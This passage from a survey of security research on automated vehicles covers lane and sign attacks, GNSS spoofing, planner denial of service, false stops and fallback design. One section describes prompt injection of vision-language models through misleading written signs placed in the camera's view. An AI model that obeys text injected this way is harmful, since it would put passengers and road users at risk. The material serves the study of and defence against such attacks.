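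Jing and colleagues put the time for this deviation at 0.918 seconds, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds that drivers take to react to something unexpected. That figure is probably too short. It is exactly the time a car at 40 km/h needs to move 5.1 m sideways if it is already heading 30° away from the road's direction, so it seems to leave out the turn itself. For a car that starts out driving straight ahead, the manoeuvre would take a sideways acceleration of at least

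2 × 5.1 m / (0.918 s)² ≈ 12 m/s²

Ordinary tyres can't provide that much grip. The swerve must have taken longer, so an attentive driver would have had a better chance of correcting it than the comparison suggests.

Tesla called Keen Lab's lane test "not a real-world concern", because drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. According to Jing and colleagues, Tesla later confirmed that their attack changes the car's behaviour, again stressed that drivers should pay attention, and mentioned no plan for a fix. Tesla relies on the driver as the fallback, as Autopilot's design intends, but the shuttle has no driver. Stray markings are also fairly common, since roadworks often leave tape and half-removed lines behind.

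### Dirty Road Can Attack

Lane-centring systems, which keep a car in the middle of its lane, are designed for roads with lane lines. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, therefore classify Keen Lab's test as an attack outside the operating domain. On that view, the stickers gave the car a false value for the attribute "lane lines present", as an attack on a domain check would, at least if the definition of a lane line excludes stickers. But neither Keen Lab nor Jing and colleagues established that the car would have stopped steering without the stickers, so their tests don't demonstrate a failed domain check.

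Sato and colleagues attacked a system inside its operating domain, on roads with intact lane lines. They designed patches that look like dirty road repairs. The real lines stay visible, but the patch's pattern makes the network detect lines that bend to one side, and the car follows them.

Misleading the network in a single image barely moves the car, because the software limits how fast the steering can turn. At 72 km/h, one false image shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm. The pattern therefore has to mislead the network over a sequence of images, and each image depends on how far the car has already turned. To account for this, the researchers simulated the car's motion and its changing view of the road while they optimised the pattern.

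They attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in ordinary cars. They created 80 attack scenarios from recorded drives and inserted the patches digitally. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they used as the average driver's reaction time. To leave its lane, a car must deviate by 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road. Between 97.5% and 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on how faint the pattern was, and they took about 0.9 seconds on average.

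Plain white lines painted over the same area were much less effective than the dirty pattern. On the largest area, they succeeded in 54% of scenarios, compared with 100% for the dirty pattern. On the smallest, they succeeded in 2.5%, compared with 66%. Real lane lines evidently offer some protection against crude fakes. Drivers would not necessarily notice the patches. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than a quarter would have taken over the steering before even the most visible pattern took effect.

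No single test combined a real patch, a real road and a moving car, so the evidence that a physical attack would work comes from several partial tests.

| Test | Result with the attack | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Printed road and patch at 1:12 scale, real camera | steering command of 24.5° to the left (23.4° predicted) | 0.9° to the right |
| Driving simulator, highway and local road | collision in every run | not reported |
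| Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h, recorded attack fed into its software | hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in 10 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 |

The Camry also had safety functions that might have prevented the collisions. Its forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. The lane departure warning never sounded, because it used the same lane detection as the steering. A domain check that relied on this lane detection to confirm regular markings would fail in the same way.

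Sato and colleagues report that no popular lane-centring system had dirty road patches on its list of conditions it can't handle. The permissive assumption treats any condition that isn't excluded as part of the operating domain, so a road with these patches is inside it. An attack using such patches would therefore refute the guarantee without falsifying any domain attribute.

The researchers tried five simple defences, including image compression, blurring and added noise. At settings mild enough not to harm normal driving, at least 99% of attacks still succeeded. The result is less certain for other cars because OpenPilot was the only production system whose code the team could study. Patterns designed for one version of its lane network worked on other versions 63% of the time on average.

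### Comparing the lane with a public map

A stored map could expose a false lane, because a sticker on the road does not change the map. Sato, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with a detector called LaneGuard in *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks*. LaneGuard is meant for ordinary cars without lidar or detailed lane maps, and needs only a smartphone-grade GNSS receiver and a public map such as OpenStreetMap.

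LaneGuard finds the car's position on the map and estimates its heading from successive positions. Public maps usually show the middle of the road, not the individual lanes, so LaneGuard shifts the map's line sideways until it passes through the car. It then measures the area between this line r(x) and the centre of the detected lane ℓ(x) over the next 20 m:

δ = ∫₀²⁰ |r(x) − ℓ(x)| dx

δ averaged 28.6 m² (an average gap of 1.4 m) in normal driving and 141.1 m² (7.1 m) during attacks with dirty road patches. With the alarm threshold at 89.8 m² (about 4.5 m), LaneGuard detected 89% of the attacks in 80 scenarios and raised false alarms in 12% of the images from 11,558 short stretches of normal driving.

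At 20 images a second, that is more than two false alarms a second on average, far too many for each one to trigger a fallback. Combining several images did not help, because many errors came from a mismatch between the car and the map that persisted from one image to the next. For example, if the car's estimated position was slightly too far ahead, a bend seemed to start early.

LaneGuard did better on a 2 km stretch of highway, where it raised no false alarms and missed a simulated attack in only four single images, each lasting a twentieth of a second. But the drive lasted only a minute, at about 120 km/h, and the researchers simulated the attack by adding a typical deviation to the detected lane.

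They did not test an attacker who bends the lane slowly enough to keep δ below the threshold. They expected such an attack to give the driver time to react, which again does not help a driverless shuttle. However, the shuttle's makers need to map only 10 km of road, so they could record the lanes precisely and set a much lower threshold.

LaneGuard uses the vehicle's position to detect a false lane, so it makes the opposite assumption to LD3, the defence against FusionRipper, which uses the camera to detect a false position. LaneGuard also needs a map from an independent source, because a map built from the camera's own images can't serve as an independent check on the camera. Some newer driving systems build their map, including lane dividers, crossings and road boundaries, from sensor data as they drive, and *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous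 Driving* presents a roadside attack that disrupts this process.

### Do attacks on road signs work on production cars?

Researchers have attacked sign recognition in much the same way as lane detection. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla’s Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* reports that Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, used harmless-looking stickers to make a stop sign read as a 45 mph speed limit. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs under real driving conditions. Most other studies tested only research models.

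In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four car models from leading brands in the American market. They estimate that the systems they tested make up at least a third of those sold in the United States in 2023. They focused on hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign stop the software from detecting it, and used stop signs and 25 mph signs. They designed the stickers using publicly available recognition models because the cars' own software is secret.

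In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method, the stickers had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. On the research models, the reproduced attacks achieved rates close to the published ones or higher, so poor reproduction doesn't explain the difference.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to a design they call *spatial memorization*. Once a commercial system has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. To plant a false sign, one success is enough. If there are *n* such moments and each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chances are

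hiding: pⁿ  planting: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten moments, the two attacks differ enormously.

| Success at each moment | Real sign stays hidden | False sign registers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | practically 100% |
| 99% | 90% | practically 100% |

The moments are not independent, because a sticker that works from 30 m will often work from 29 m, but the direction of the effect is the same either way. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with full knowledge of the recognition model.

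The effect on a domain check depends on what the sign means. If a roadworks sign marks the end of the domain, memory makes the sign hard to hide, which protects against false acceptance. But if a motorway sign marks the beginning, one brief false detection could be enough to cause a false acceptance. The phantom experiments make this more worrying because they produced false signs in a fraction of a second. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the commercial cars, so their low success rate is not evidence that the cars are safe against such signs.

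The average of 6.67% can also mislead, because it comes from two combinations in which the attack worked reliably and 28 in which it failed. An attacker who can buy or rent the same car model can find out which attacks work before using one, and a success would probably carry over to other cars with the same software. The researchers developed the stickers for the Tesla lane attacks this way, using a car of the same model whose output they could observe. The commercial tests are good evidence that attacks designed on research models seldom transfer, but weaker evidence about an attacker who can practise on the target.

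### Written instructions in the scene

Some recent robots and experimental vehicles use a large vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes and choose an action. Because such a model can read text, an attacker can manipulate it with ordinary words. In *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading written signs in the camera's view. The attack is a form of *prompt injection*, in which a model treats text as an instruction when it should treat it as information.

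Burbano and colleagues used a program to search for effective wording and generate the signs. They tested the method in four applications: emergency drone landing, autonomous driving, tracking an object from the air, and a real robotic vehicle. It consistently outperformed earlier attacks.

Readable text has practical advantages for an attacker over stickers that exploit a network's response to fine patterns. Engineers want these models to read signs from different angles and in different light, and that ability also helps a false sign work. Passers-by can read the sign too, but they may not realise it is aimed at a machine. A vehicle can't ignore all text, because signs such as "road closed" and "detour" give legitimate instructions.

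A vision-language model could also perform part of a domain check, such as judging whether a road is dry or open. A sign saying that it is might then cause a false acceptance without changing the road or hiding anything. Burbano and colleagues did not test this use. The drone experiment is also relevant because an emergency landing is a fallback. A drone that correctly recognises that it must land could still choose the wrong place if its model follows a false sign.

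The same weakness could affect defences built on these models. The detector of Aldeen and colleagues compares a vehicle's satellite track with a vision-language model's description of its movement, which text in the video might alter. As a precaution, designers could let written text make a vehicle more cautious but never let it establish that a condition of the domain holds. A sign reading "road closed" could then stop the shuttle, while "road dry" would have no effect. This would prevent false acceptances based on text, but anyone with a printed sign could still stop the shuttle.

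## False exits: making a vehicle stop, land or refuse to go

A printed "road closed" sign can stop the shuttle because the shuttle is designed to stop when in doubt. Several defences in earlier sections follow the same principle. They return "outside" when the satellite position is missing, when the point cloud no longer fits the map, or when random points fill part of the lidar's view. These rules prevent false acceptances, but they also let an attacker cause a false exit, a false rejection during a journey that triggers the fallback as if the vehicle had left its domain.

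Causing a false exit is often easier than causing a false acceptance. An attacker who wants the check to accept a shuttle at 12 km needs a false position that is plausible and agrees with the other sensors. Getting a shuttle rejected at 5 km only requires making any one of the four conditions in the check's formula appear false, and each attribute that engineers add to the domain gives the attacker another option. The false reading doesn't have to be plausible if the check treats implausible readings as a reason to stop.

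### Ships at the airport

The best-documented case probably concerns drones, although most of the evidence comes from ships. Many consumer drones used to have a simple domain check called a geofence. In the version made by DJI, a Chinese manufacturer, the drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned its pilot if it was in or near one, and would not enter (Fortune, 2015). Because airports are no-fly zones, a false GPS position at an airport can make such a drone land or keep it from flying.

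*Above Us Only Stars* (2019), by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates conflict and security, searched ship-tracking records from January 2013 to November 2018 for ships that falsely reported being at a civilian airport. The records came from the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their satellite-derived positions. The analysts compared the tracks with those of other ships to rule out faulty equipment, and counted one instance each time a ship reported such a position.

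This search found the 9,883 instances and 1,311 ships mentioned earlier. Previous public reports had identified fewer than 450 ships. The earliest instance was in February 2016. The Black Sea ports of Gelendzhik (4,659) and Sochi (2,506) accounted for most of the instances, partly because heavy shipping there provides many receivers. In at least 7,910 instances, the ship was outside Russian territorial waters.

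C4ADS found spoofing in the Kerch Strait, between Crimea and the Russian mainland, on only two days, 15 September 2016 and 15 May 2018, and President Putin visited the new bridge there on both. On the second day, at least 24 anchored ships reported positions at Anapa airport, more than 65 km away. At a remote shipyard near Vladivostok in September 2017, the only moored ship reported a position at the city's airport within minutes of a speech by Putin at the yard.

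C4ADS inferred from these patterns that the spoofing was probably meant to protect Russian leaders and their residences by triggering geofences on commercial drones. The data come only from ships, so they can't show whether any drone landed or turned back. Other evidence also suggests drone defence. Much of the spoofing took place near airspace closed to aircraft, and documentation for one Russian military system describes forcing drones to land with a false navigation field, though a representative of its maker denied that the security services used it at the Kremlin. The journalist Atherton reports that Dana Goward of the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, who contributed to the investigation, wrote that the link with Putin's movements "reinforces speculation" about drone defence.

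C4ADS counted only ships that appeared at airports, so it would have missed a ship whose false position was in open water. Atherton nevertheless treats the airports as a common factor that the investigation discovered. Other sources give better evidence that the spoofers chose airports. In June 2017 the captain of the merchant ship *Atria* reported that his navigation system placed him at Gelendzhik airport, about 20 km away, and more than two dozen ships reported similar disruption that day. Data from a fitness app also showed people in central Moscow apparently jumping to airport runways.

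The signals in Syria were different. They imitated GPS satellites but carried no valid navigation data, so a receiver would appear connected but could not calculate a position. C4ADS and researchers from the University of Texas at Austin analysed three recordings from a GPS receiver on the International Space Station and traced the interference to Russia's Khmeimim airbase. C4ADS points out that fighters in Syria often remove the geofences from their drones, in which case a false airport position would not trigger a landing. A drone without a domain check can't make a false exit, but it also has nothing to keep it away from a real airport.

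False airport positions have since appeared elsewhere. Windward's *Widespread GPS Jamming Hits 1,000-plus Ships in the Middle East* reports interference with more than 1,100 vessels in the Gulf within 24 hours in 2026, with some ships falsely placed at airports and a nuclear power plant. A false airport position would now have less effect on many consumer drones because DJI has replaced its enforced no-fly zones with warnings, starting in Britain and several EU countries in January 2024 and reaching the United States a year later (DJI, 2025). The company cited better regulation and the operator's responsibility, not spoofing, as its reasons. A pilot who can see that the drone is over a harbour can dismiss a warning about an airport, but a fully automated drone has no pilot to do so.

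### A traffic cone on the bonnet

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous protest group called Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless taxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A car with a cone on it turned on its flashing lights and stayed put until somebody removed the cone, as KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023) describes. The group did this dozens of times over a few months to cars from Waymo and Cruise, a company then owned by General Motors.

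The group opposed a plan to let both companies carry paying passengers throughout the city at all hours. It announced a "Week of Cone" before a regulator's vote scheduled for 13 July and told participants to choose empty cars, according to *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023). Cruise said the protests had little effect on its fleet. The regulator approved the expansion in August.

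The cone on the car was a real object, so this was interference rather than spoofing, and any sensor that detected the cone gave a true reading. Defences that authenticate a signal or compare several sensors would only have confirmed that it was there. A human driver would have got out and removed it, which a driverless car can't do.

Neither company explained to reporters why the cone stopped its cars. The software may have classified it as an obstacle, a blocked sensor or a sign of roadworks. If a clear bonnet was a condition of the operating domain, the cars had left their domain and the check was correct. Otherwise, they were still inside it when they stopped. The protest worked in either case, so a manufacturer can't prevent this kind of interference just by making its domain check more accurate.

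### Planners that stop for roadside objects

A vehicle may also stop for an object that isn't in its way. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) looks for this problem in behavioural planners, the software that decides whether a car should continue, stop or change lanes. The paper calls the failure *semantic denial of service*, because the program keeps running normally but makes such cautious decisions that the car can't complete its journey.

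The testing tool PlanFuzz adds ordinary objects such as boxes, bicycles and other vehicles to a simulated scene. Its rules ensure that a sensible driver would carry on; for instance, static objects must stay out of the car's lane. If the planner still decides not to proceed, it has made a mistake. PlanFuzz measures how close each scene brings the planner to that decision, then develops the closest scenes further.

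The researchers tested three planners from Baidu Apollo and Autoware, starting from 11,912 situations, and found nine vulnerabilities. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. Their testing tool, PlanFuzz, took 46 seconds on average to find a vulnerability from a suitable starting situation. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the nine in 24 hours.

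In one simulation, a car running Autoware stopped on a clear road because of cardboard boxes beside it. It had not moved half an hour later, and its code would have kept it there indefinitely. In another, a car running Apollo waited indefinitely at an empty junction because its planner treated parked bicycles as traffic with right of way. The team also drove a real car past a box and a bin in a car park and fed the recorded sensor data to Autoware, which decided to stop in every frame. Because a person was driving, this test confirmed the planner's decision but did not show what an automated car would do on a public road.

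Only one of the nine vulnerabilities looks like a programming error. The other eight come from large safety margins or from cautious assumptions about what other road users intend. Smaller margins would prevent some unnecessary stops but might allow a collision. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink at low speed, when a car needs less room, but leave the design of such margins to later work.

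These planners did not check an operating domain, and their sensor readings were accurate. But a domain check with wide margins has the same weakness, and spoofing would let an attacker exploit it without leaving anything on the road. In an earlier experiment, a false lidar wall kept a small automated vehicle from moving for as long as the attack lasted. Wan told NPR, in its report on the cone protests, that overcautious programming might also help explain the behaviour of driverless cars in San Francisco, but his research did not examine Waymo's or Cruise's software.

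### The San Francisco power cut

Engineers usually accept false exits because they assume a stopped vehicle is safe. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco tested that assumption without any attacker. The fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and put out many traffic lights.

Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions on the day of a power outage. The surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also affected mobile phone networks.

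A modest overload can cause long delays. Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute they keep up, but at 150 the backlog grows by 50 a minute. After ten minutes, 500 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask for help waits five minutes. The real delays may have been worse, because stopped cars also blocked other cars, which could then need help too.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, almost two per car. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it, which leaves about 64 stops that may have required retrieval.

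One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41. Firefighters on their way to the substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but the cars clearly caused these particular delays.

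It is unclear whether these were false exits. The cars were designed to handle unlit traffic lights, so they had not clearly left their domain. They were uncertain, and a car waiting for confirmation blocks the road just as one that has concluded it is outside its domain does. Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no apparent software failure in the cars.

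Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross unlit junctions more decisively. This should reduce unnecessary stops, but the cars' decisions will depend partly on that information being correct. At a later city hearing, Waymo apologised and agreed with officials that companies relied too much on emergency crews to move stopped cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

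A mass stoppage in the Chinese city of Wuhan was more dangerous for passengers. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze, trapping some people for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The Republic carried reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries, but videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

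An attacker might be able to cause a similar stoppage by interfering with a signal that many cars share. The spoofing at Kerch gave false positions to at least 24 ships on one day. If every car in a fleet treated an impossible position as a reason to stop, one false signal could stop all the cars in range, and their requests for help would reach the remote staff at the same time. No one has published an experiment that tests this on a fleet.

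### A minimum standard for stopping

Whether a car stopped in a traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition depends on the definition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines the term as a stop meant to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss, but doesn't specify where the vehicle should stop.

In a 2022 essay published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposed distinguishing the *attainable* minimal risk condition from the *expected* one. The attainable condition is the best state that the automated driving system can reach with whatever equipment still works. The expected condition is what a working system should reach, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. As a minimum standard, Smith wants the vehicle to stop outside any active traffic lane, unless the road or a fault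 in the rest of the vehicle makes that impossible.

If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane meets both standards, because no driver could reach the shoulder. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, the system may be unable to detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear, and stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. Smith would still count this as a failure of the system, because the car could physically have reached the shoulder.

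At SAE automation level 3, a person must be ready to take over, while at level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith's main argument is that if any stop the system can manage counts as a minimal risk condition, then every system that reliably stops is level 4 and level 3 has no purpose. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he applied this to the power cut, writing that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

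Smith admits that it is hard to draw a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either. Attacks are similarly hard to classify, because a manufacturer could argue that an attacker's laser is part of the road environment and therefore excuses a stop in the lane. Smith's example of a blizzard suggests that the laser is no excuse. The blizzard excuses the stop because it makes the road impassable for both conventional and automated vehicles, whereas interference with a lidar would not stop a human driver from reaching the shoulder.

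The minimum standard is especially useful against attackers. If the fallback only has to achieve what the system can still manage, an attacker lowers the standard with every sensor they disable, and stopping the car anywhere counts as success.

The new United Nations rules leave this question largely open. They use the term "mitigated risk condition", for which a proposed guidance text, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lists several possible results: stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking space. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes clarifying that vehicles must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving their domain. But the regulation doesn't define an unsafe location, and manufacturers don't have to report a completed stop in one, according to SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on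 the reporting rules.

### The fallback's own domain

A fallback is safe only under certain conditions, so it has an operating domain of its own. Write D_F for the set of states from which the fallback can bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Its guarantee is

if x ∈ D_F when the fallback starts, then it ends safely

Engineers can prepare for an ordinary exit. They could build a lay-by just before the shuttle's 10 km limit, for example. A false exit can begin anywhere on the route, so to be safe against one the fallback must work from every state in the shuttle's domain:

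D ⊆ D_F

Random faults can also stop a vehicle anywhere, but seldom in the worst place. Suppose the shuttle's route includes a level crossing that takes up 10 m of the 10 km. A fault that stops the shuttle at a random point leaves it on the crossing about once in 1,000 times. An attacker who can choose the moment could aim for the crossing every time.

Each kind of fallback depends on different information and fails in different circumstances.

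| Fallback | What it needs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | working brakes | level crossing, fast road, route of an ambulance |
| Pull over | lane edges, nearby traffic, a clear shoulder | lidar or camera gives false readings |
| Ask remote staff | a radio link and someone free to answer | power cut, jamming, many requests at once |
| Land a drone | height and clear ground below | over water or a crowd |
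| Fly a drone home | its true position | GNSS spoofing |

Braking in the lane needs the least information, so it is the hardest to disrupt, but it gives the vehicle the least choice about where it stops. Pulling over is usually safer if the sensors are right. If a removal attack hides a parked car on the shoulder, the shuttle may drive into it. The shuttle would have to check D_F before choosing a manoeuvre, and if it uses the same readings y for this, an attacker who caused the false exit may also falsify the second check.

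A drone that flies home after its position becomes doubtful still needs that position to find its way. Separate sensors for the fallback would help, as long as the attacker can't tamper with them too. For instance, a downward-facing camera could help a drone find clear ground without GNSS, though a misleading sign might still cause errors in software that reads text.

Remote staff can add judgment that the vehicle lacks, but they may see the scene only through its cameras, and the vehicle may overrule them. Smith speculates that Waymo's cars might have rejected every suggestion from remote staff during the power cut. Letting staff overrule a car's sensors can help it recover from a false exit, but it also allows staff who are mistaken or deceived to send the car into real danger.

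## From a deceived sensor to a dangerous movement

A false reading is dangerous only if it gets through the software between the sensor and the wheels. Most of the lidar and camera experiments stopped at the object detector, once it missed a car or reported one that wasn't there. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2022), a survey of attacks on the AI in self-driving cars, reports that 74.6% of studies tested only the attacked component. According to the survey, an attack can fool a camera's object detector up to 98% of the time and still not affect the tracking software.

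### Stop signs and braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured this gap for stickers that hide stop signs from object detectors. They printed signs with the most effective published patterns, filmed them from the road at distances from 45 m down to 4 m, and recorded how often four detectors missed them. In a simulator, they deleted stop-sign detections at those rates while a full set of driving software controlled the car. The best attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against its detector, yet the car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

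That 71.2% was against YOLOv2, an older detector, and its detection rates at each distance explain much of the puzzle.

| Distance to the sign | Sign detected, no stickers | Sign detected, stickers |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The success rate is the average share of missed signs over nine distance ranges. Five of those ranges lie beyond 20 m, where this detector almost never finds the sign even without stickers. The same calculation gives a "success rate" of 66.4% when there are no stickers. The stickers made a real difference only in the last few metres, too late to stop the car from braking.

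A car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop. At 15 to 20 m, a newer detector, YOLOv3, still found one of the altered signs in 90.4% of images. A car taking ten images a second would capture at least three over that stretch. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss the sign in all three about once in 1,100 approaches. The simulation also deleted detections independently. Real misses tend to come in runs, because the same glare or viewing angle lasts for several images, so tracking may have been easier in the simulation than it would be on a real road.

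Stop-sign attacks can still work. When Wang and colleagues designed stickers that accounted for the car's braking and the sign's apparent size, violations rose by around 70% (presumably percentage points, since the earlier attacks had caused none). The earlier attacks failed largely because their designers targeted only the detector. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes a lack of research on why some attacks on a model never affect the whole vehicle.

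### How an error spreads

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, address that question for cars, ground robots and drones. They draw on 121 papers to describe attacks with a System Error Propagation Graph (SEPG). Each node is an attack, a component error, or a physical consequence such as a collision. Arrows lead from one or more nodes to the next, and each has a condition.

Many conditions concern how precisely the attacker controls the error, whether it lasts across frames (single images or scans), and how close the false event is to the vehicle. Others concern the vehicle's design, such as "lidar dominates the sensor fusion". An error stops propagating at the first condition it doesn't meet.

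The ratings are coarse, mostly low, medium or high. Two experts drew each graph separately and then reconciled their versions. Fifteen security researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on every point. This is good evidence that the graphs represent the papers accurately, but not that the papers' findings hold for real vehicles. Only 53% approved of the way the graphs represent uncertainty.

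Zhang and colleagues use a false lead vehicle as their worked example. An attacker spoofs a car's lidar to create a ghost, an object that exists only in the readings, so that the car brakes hard. They consider the obvious method, placing the ghost directly in front of the car, correct in principle but not always practical. A real car less than 5 m away returns a dense cloud of points, which is hard to fake against modern lidars and robust detectors.

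The attacker can instead create a ghost farther away and make it move. The tracking software then estimates its speed, and the prediction software works out where it will be. If the ghost starts at distance d₀ and seems to drive at speed u while the real car drives at v, the predicted gap after time t is

d(t) = d₀ − (v − u)t

A ghost 30 m ahead that seems to be moving 8 m/s slower than the car would be only 6 m away after three seconds. The planner brakes hard for that predicted conflict, although the attacker didn't have to place anything close to the car.

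Prediction magnifies the attacker's mistakes too. The best injected shapes jitter by 35 cm, so a speed calculated from two scans could be wrong by 3.5 m/s, which becomes an error of more than 10 m over three seconds. The ghost therefore has to move consistently over many scans. Zhang and colleagues believe existing techniques can achieve this, but the precise shapes were achieved on an older lidar without timing randomization. Their experiments covered other attacks, so this one is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

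### Why many attacks stop short

Sensor fusion is one obstacle for an attacker. If the attacker removes a car from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the review, researchers had tested only four against a system with sensor fusion.

Many attacks must also succeed in frame after frame, because trackers and Kalman filters correct brief errors. In one study of attacks on prediction software, sustaining the error for six frames was much harder than causing it once. Attackers rarely know which sensors and software a vehicle uses. Zhang and colleagues doubt one published attack, which uses false GPS positions to distort a lidar's point cloud, because planning it requires the victim's own lidar data.

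Whether an attack works also depends on the details of production software. Researchers have successfully attacked Baidu Apollo's neural network for predicting movement, but Apollo uses it only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings. Otherwise it relies mainly on the lanes. Apollo may also skip prediction for objects that barely move, in which case an attack based on a parked car's predicted path would have no effect. A false lead vehicle would also be less effective on a marked road, where Apollo would base the vehicle's predicted path mostly on its lane.

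Misread signs, slow detection and wrong predictions cause harm only in certain scenes. But a false position can cause errors throughout the driving system, because object detection, prediction and planning all depend on the vehicle's estimate of its location.

### Twelve overlooked attacks

Zhang and colleagues used the graphs to identify 12 attacks that earlier research had largely overlooked. They tested three of these attacks on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, by introducing the error directly into the data or software.

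| Error introduced | Result in the example shown |
|---|---|
| Nearby car labelled a motorcycle for half a second | tracker discarded the car's history, so the software stopped predicting its path |
| Lidar data delayed by one second | fused detector missed a vehicle 10 m ahead |
| Car's own position shifted by less than 1 m | software predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car |

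These examples confirm that the errors can spread as the graphs predict. They don't show how often that happens, or whether an attacker could cause the initial errors on the road. The delay test is perhaps the most relevant to fusion, because the lidar's data were all genuine but late.

Some of the nine untested attacks would falsify two sensors together, such as camera and lidar or GNSS and inertial sensors, to defeat sensor fusion. Another would place ghost objects beside the road to make an overcautious planner stop the vehicle. Cardboard boxes had this effect in the PlanFuzz simulations.

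### Disagreements between the reviews

In an earlier review, *SoK*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) made such attacks look much easier. They covered 71 papers on self-driving cars, drones and automated guided vehicles (used in warehouses, for example). They traced 44 routes from a sensor to a movement and combined them with known spoofing techniques, which gave 103 possible attacks. Earlier researchers had already carried out 26 of these, and Xu, Han and colleagues judged that most of the other 77 would be easy to carry out.

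They tested two new methods for the cases they considered less certain. In recorded lidar data, placing a drone near the car ahead made a detector locate that car too far to the left. In a simulated city, added objects and patches made mapping software mistake a junction for a stretch of straight road it had already visited.

The reviews count different things, so their totals of 77 and 12 aren't comparable, but they do disagree about how difficult attacks are. Xu and colleagues reason that once an attacker has falsified the vehicle's estimate of its own state or its surroundings, wrong actions will follow. Zhang and colleagues attach a condition to each of those steps. The stop-sign experiment supports Zhang and colleagues' more cautious view, because the detectors missed many signs and the car still stopped. The 77 attacks are better read as a list of places to look for weaknesses than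 as a count of working attacks.

The reviews also differ on fusion. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) examined 48 studies of attacks on the perception of road vehicles, of which seven dealt with fusion and 15 included real-world tests. They reject the assumption that fusion is inherently secure and object that researchers often recommend it as a remedy without testing it. Zhang and colleagues regard fusion as a serious obstacle for attackers, though not a guaranteed defence. The FusionRipper results fit both views, since fusion usually limited the error but sometimes made it grow.

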